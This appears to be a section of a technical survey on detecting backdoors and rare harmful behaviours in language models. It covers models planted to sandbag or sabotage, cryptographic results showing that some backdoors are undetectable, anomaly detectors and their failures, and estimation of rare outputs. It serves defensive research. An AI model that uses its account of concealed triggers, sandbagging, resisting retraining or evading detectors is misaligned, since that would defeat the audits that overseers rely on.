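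The case against test models with planted behaviours is strongest for behaviours that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour may change a small, easily interpreted part of the model, while a behaviour learned gradually from varied data may be more diffuse. Anthropic also warns that artificial behaviours may not represent those of real models. A tool could therefore succeed on every test model and still miss important behaviours in real ones. The concealment in a test model can also be unrealistic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both benign ones, although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

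Test models may also be harder to catch than natural ones. Cedar and Oak learned directly when to underperform, so they never had to work it out. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about which tasks to fail and how badly, and could reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also represent its own deception more clearly internally, which would make probes more effective. But they also note that such a model might resist the further training that unlocked Cedar so easily.

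Varying how a behaviour is planted answers part of the objection. *AuditBench* showed that a tool can seem to help on models trained one way and to hurt on models trained another, which a benchmark using a single training method would have missed. Marks and colleagues and Hua and colleagues went further by teaching their models facts that led to some of the behaviour, instead of demonstrating every instance. The few natural cases also help, such as the censorship in Qwen2.5 that Haselhorst and colleagues found using a matched reference model. However, there are too few to give a detection rate, and nobody can count the misses without a known answer.

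*AuditBench* also produced an accidental test. In about 11% of the training pairs used to penalise confessions, a bug had put user messages where the model's answers should have been. As a result, some models learned to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. The researchers found this when a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, and they corrected the data and retrained the models. They did not need interpretability tools to find the fault, because it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts. The same scan would probably have missed a fault that appeared only when two rare conditions were met together.

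## Whether detection can be guaranteed

A success rate describes the models on which researchers measured it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, but a developer cannot infer from this how well it would detect a backdoor built in another way. A guarantee limits the chance of error for every case in a stated class, including the one an opponent would pick. The earlier calculation about random prompts is a modest guarantee because it holds for any model.

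### What the 2022 theorem rules out

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently, even with full access to the model's weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude from results like this that no detector can be complete, and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

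The theorem concerns the worst case and a designer who sets out to hide something. Ordinary training is not designed to hide anything, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to find a typical backdoor made by fine-tuning or a behaviour that nobody planted.

It also concerns an investigator who has only the model. It is easier to check whether a particular prompt contains a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses that task as a game.

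### A game between attacker and defender

The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, and it has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, a random draw from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
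4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with x\*.

The defender can examine the function in full and draw further inputs from D, then must accept or reject the pair. The defender wins by accepting the ordinary pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so random guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

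One example is the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one of 1,024 equally likely inputs and 0 on the rest. If f returns 1 on input a, and the randomly chosen trigger x\* is not a, then f returns 0 on x\*. Since f\* must differ from f on the trigger, it returns 1 on x\* and 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. This fails only when the input is a, so the defender wins 1,023 times in 1,024.

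The attacker must fix f before the trigger x\* is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, f could answer 1 only on x\*, and f\* could answer 1 only on some other random input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would then receive a function that answers 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0. No strategy could beat guessing, because the backdoor would have made x\* look like any ordinary input.

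Real attackers don't have this restriction and can pick a trigger that suits the model. The game's guarantees therefore apply to methods that can plant a backdoor with almost any trigger.

### Rare triggers and the VC dimension

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can output either 0 or 1 on any single input, but none outputs 1 on two different inputs.

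For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is nearly certain if ε is far smaller than 1/d.

Detection can fail otherwise. Suppose D consists of d equally likely inputs, and the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers on them. Changing a function's answer on one input affects a fraction 1/d of inputs and produces another function in the class, which looks no stranger than the original.

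When ε is small enough, the defender can use the suspect function to label a modest random sample, learn a new function from that sample, and compare the two functions' answers on the doubtful input. With about 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that the sample includes any altered input is at most one in five, so the new function will usually predict the original answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes errors from altered samples very unlikely.

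Rarity therefore helps the defender here. Random testing fails on rare triggers because it has to find them, whereas this defender has already received the doubtful input. For the earlier trigger with two independent keys, ε is one in 100 million, so the guarantee requires a VC dimension well below 100 million. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, and large language models have billions, so they probably don't meet this condition.

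### What a defender can compute

The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study what is possible in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the same method of relearning and voting gives an efficient defence. They show that the reverse does not always hold by constructing an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, using a model of computation in which programs can consult a random function.

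No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class that includes almost any practical program, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that programs can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the source.

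Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find networks hard to reverse engineer. A defender who also has the training data and a record of training might have enough information to find the trigger anyway.

Decision trees give a more encouraging result. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches any given leaf that is 20 checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ending at a leaf that deep.

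Suppose an attacker changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both the original tree and the altered one also gets a changed answer. These make up at least 1/2ᵏ of all inputs, where k is the combined length of the two paths, so k must be at least 40 and one path must have at least 20 questions. The long path is almost certainly the one in the altered tree, because a random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original. The defender therefore only has to run the suspect tree once and reject if the path is too long.

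A path of 20 questions is a conjunction of 20 conditions, so this defence detects a conjunctive trigger by its number of conditions. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer as well as the answer itself. However, the defence depends on how the function is written. Their example, found by Thomas Read, is a pair of Boolean formulas that differ on a single input. Every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so checking individual gates for rare events would reveal nothing, even though the rare conjunction is obvious in an equivalent version of the formula.

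They treat behaviours that nobody planted as a separate case. A defence that relearns the function may be of little use against these behaviours, because a similar learning process produced them. A mechanistic defence might still work if the mechanism behind the behaviour is active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

### Flagging an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

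The proposed method finds an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the output on each new input. For example, suppose the explanation of how a model answers coding questions does not involve the year. If stating in a prompt that the year is 2024 changes the answer, the explanation fails and the method flags the prompt.

This does not require anyone to locate the behaviour or know which of the many possible implementations training produced, because a departure from the explanation counts wherever it occurs. A person does not have to understand the explanation either. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm would use it.

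The term "explanation" still needs a precise definition. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discussed an attempt to define it by formalising heuristic arguments, which support mathematical claims without proving them.

Even a good definition would not separate harmful reasons from harmless new ones, and a useful model has to handle new situations. The method could also miss a model that pursues one aim by behaving well in tests and badly afterwards, if the explanation is broad enough to cover both.

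### Tests with Alice and Bob

Without a formal definition, researchers have tested a simpler version that looks for statistically unusual activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, including "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained another set, including "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with four names from the first set, then tested them on hard questions with 24 other names, half of them from the second set.

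One of the scores, the squared Mahalanobis distance, can be written as

z₁² + z₂² + … ,

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which the activation departs from its trusted average, along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. The sum covers all directions, so nobody has to know which one matters, but a weak signal can get lost in it. With 4,096 directions and normally distributed activations, trusted prompts score 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 91. A departure of 10 standard deviations in one direction adds only 100. A departure of 100 adds 10,000, which is unmistakable. A signal that is almost silent on trusted prompts could easily produce one that large.

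The table gives average AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. A dash means that the paper gives no average for that combination.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, isolation compared with nearby points | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects of attention heads on the answer, isolation | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Number of active sparse features never seen on trusted prompts | – | 0.74 |
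| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.64 | – |
| Activations, with unlabelled test prompts also available | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Results differed greatly between tasks. Some detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. For Llama, the detectors averaged 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about the sentiment of texts, although the model had learned to treat the two sets of names differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The misconception probe, which Johnston and colleagues modelled on the probes that caught sleeper agents in 2024, did much worse here.

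It is also unclear what the successful detectors responded to. They did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer as on questions where it doesn't. A method that flags unusual reasons for an answer should behave like this, but so would one that flags unfamiliar kinds of name. On modular arithmetic, Mistral had barely learned the faulty rule, yet the detectors averaged 0.88, which suggests that the detectors were responding partly to the names. On every other task, one of the detectors did worse or no better with sixteen names of each kind than with one.

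Using several detectors helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis and sparse-feature detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the two mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve the average score. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

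### Estimating a probability too small to sample

Another possible assurance is an estimate of the probability that a model will do something harmful on an input from a given source, even if that probability is far too small to measure by sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such small probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model giving a chosen token as its top prediction. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per estimate.

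Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more likely than it is under the true distribution p, then corrects for this by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x). One version adjusts the distribution at each token position separately. The other changes one token at a time while taking the whole input into account, so it can exploit interactions between tokens.

Activation extrapolation does not require the event to occur in any run. Its main version splits each final activation vector into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. If the two parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial samples. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

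For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve fitted to output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
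| Importance sampling, whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better, and the version that handles interactions did best on the largest model. Its loss there was still 1.48, the same as for an estimate nearly four times too low or eleven times too high. The scores also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities.

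Importance sampling has the same difficulty finding a hidden trigger as any other search, and if it never finds the trigger, its estimate is zero. The whole-input version adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the prompt optimiser that recovered none of the triggers in Hughes and colleagues' tests.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for this reason. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input into a code called a SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but it is easy to estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. A backdoor suits this approach less well, because someone has arranged for a particular input to produce the output, and assuming randomness ignores that.

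Recombining activations could in principle work for a conjunctive trigger. If each key occurs in one prompt in 10,000, about 6.6 of 65,536 prompts contain each one. If one key affected only a and the other only b, about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would contain both. That gives the correct probability of one in 100 million, even if no prompt contained both keys. But the method recombines only the final activations. If an earlier AND gate has combined the keys, its output is 0 in every sample, and recombining the final activations cannot recover the case where it is 1. Recombining before the gate would mean running the rest of the network on the combinations, so the sorting trick would no longer apply.

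The estimate also requires a definition of the harmful output and an input distribution that gives the trigger a nonzero probability. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive in use. An exact five-token string could then have a probability near 10⁻²³, far below any probability in their tests.

### Newer estimators

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs with a method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution and keeps those that bring the target token closest to being the top prediction. It then varies the activations it kept, raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth give an estimate of one in a billion.

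They scored the estimates without first adjusting them to the true probabilities, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Under a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with activation recombination on the two-layer model. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new method when the loss penalised underestimates more heavily. An auditor worried about missing a catastrophe might prefer that bias. But both methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, and neither paper tested a planted trigger.

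*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a steered copy of the model that produces bad answers more often. Its estimates of how often the models flattered users or invented facts were at least as accurate as those from ordinary sampling at every sample size. This method helps with a behaviour that appears in only one in 10,000 randomly sampled answers to a given prompt, but not with finding the prompt that triggers it.

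The Alignment Research Center has moved to studying simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. But the networks have random weights, so they contain no learned triggers.

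The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which is that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Proving it would not guarantee detection, because an algorithm that only matched the accuracy of a million random prompts could not reliably distinguish a probability of one in 100 million from zero.
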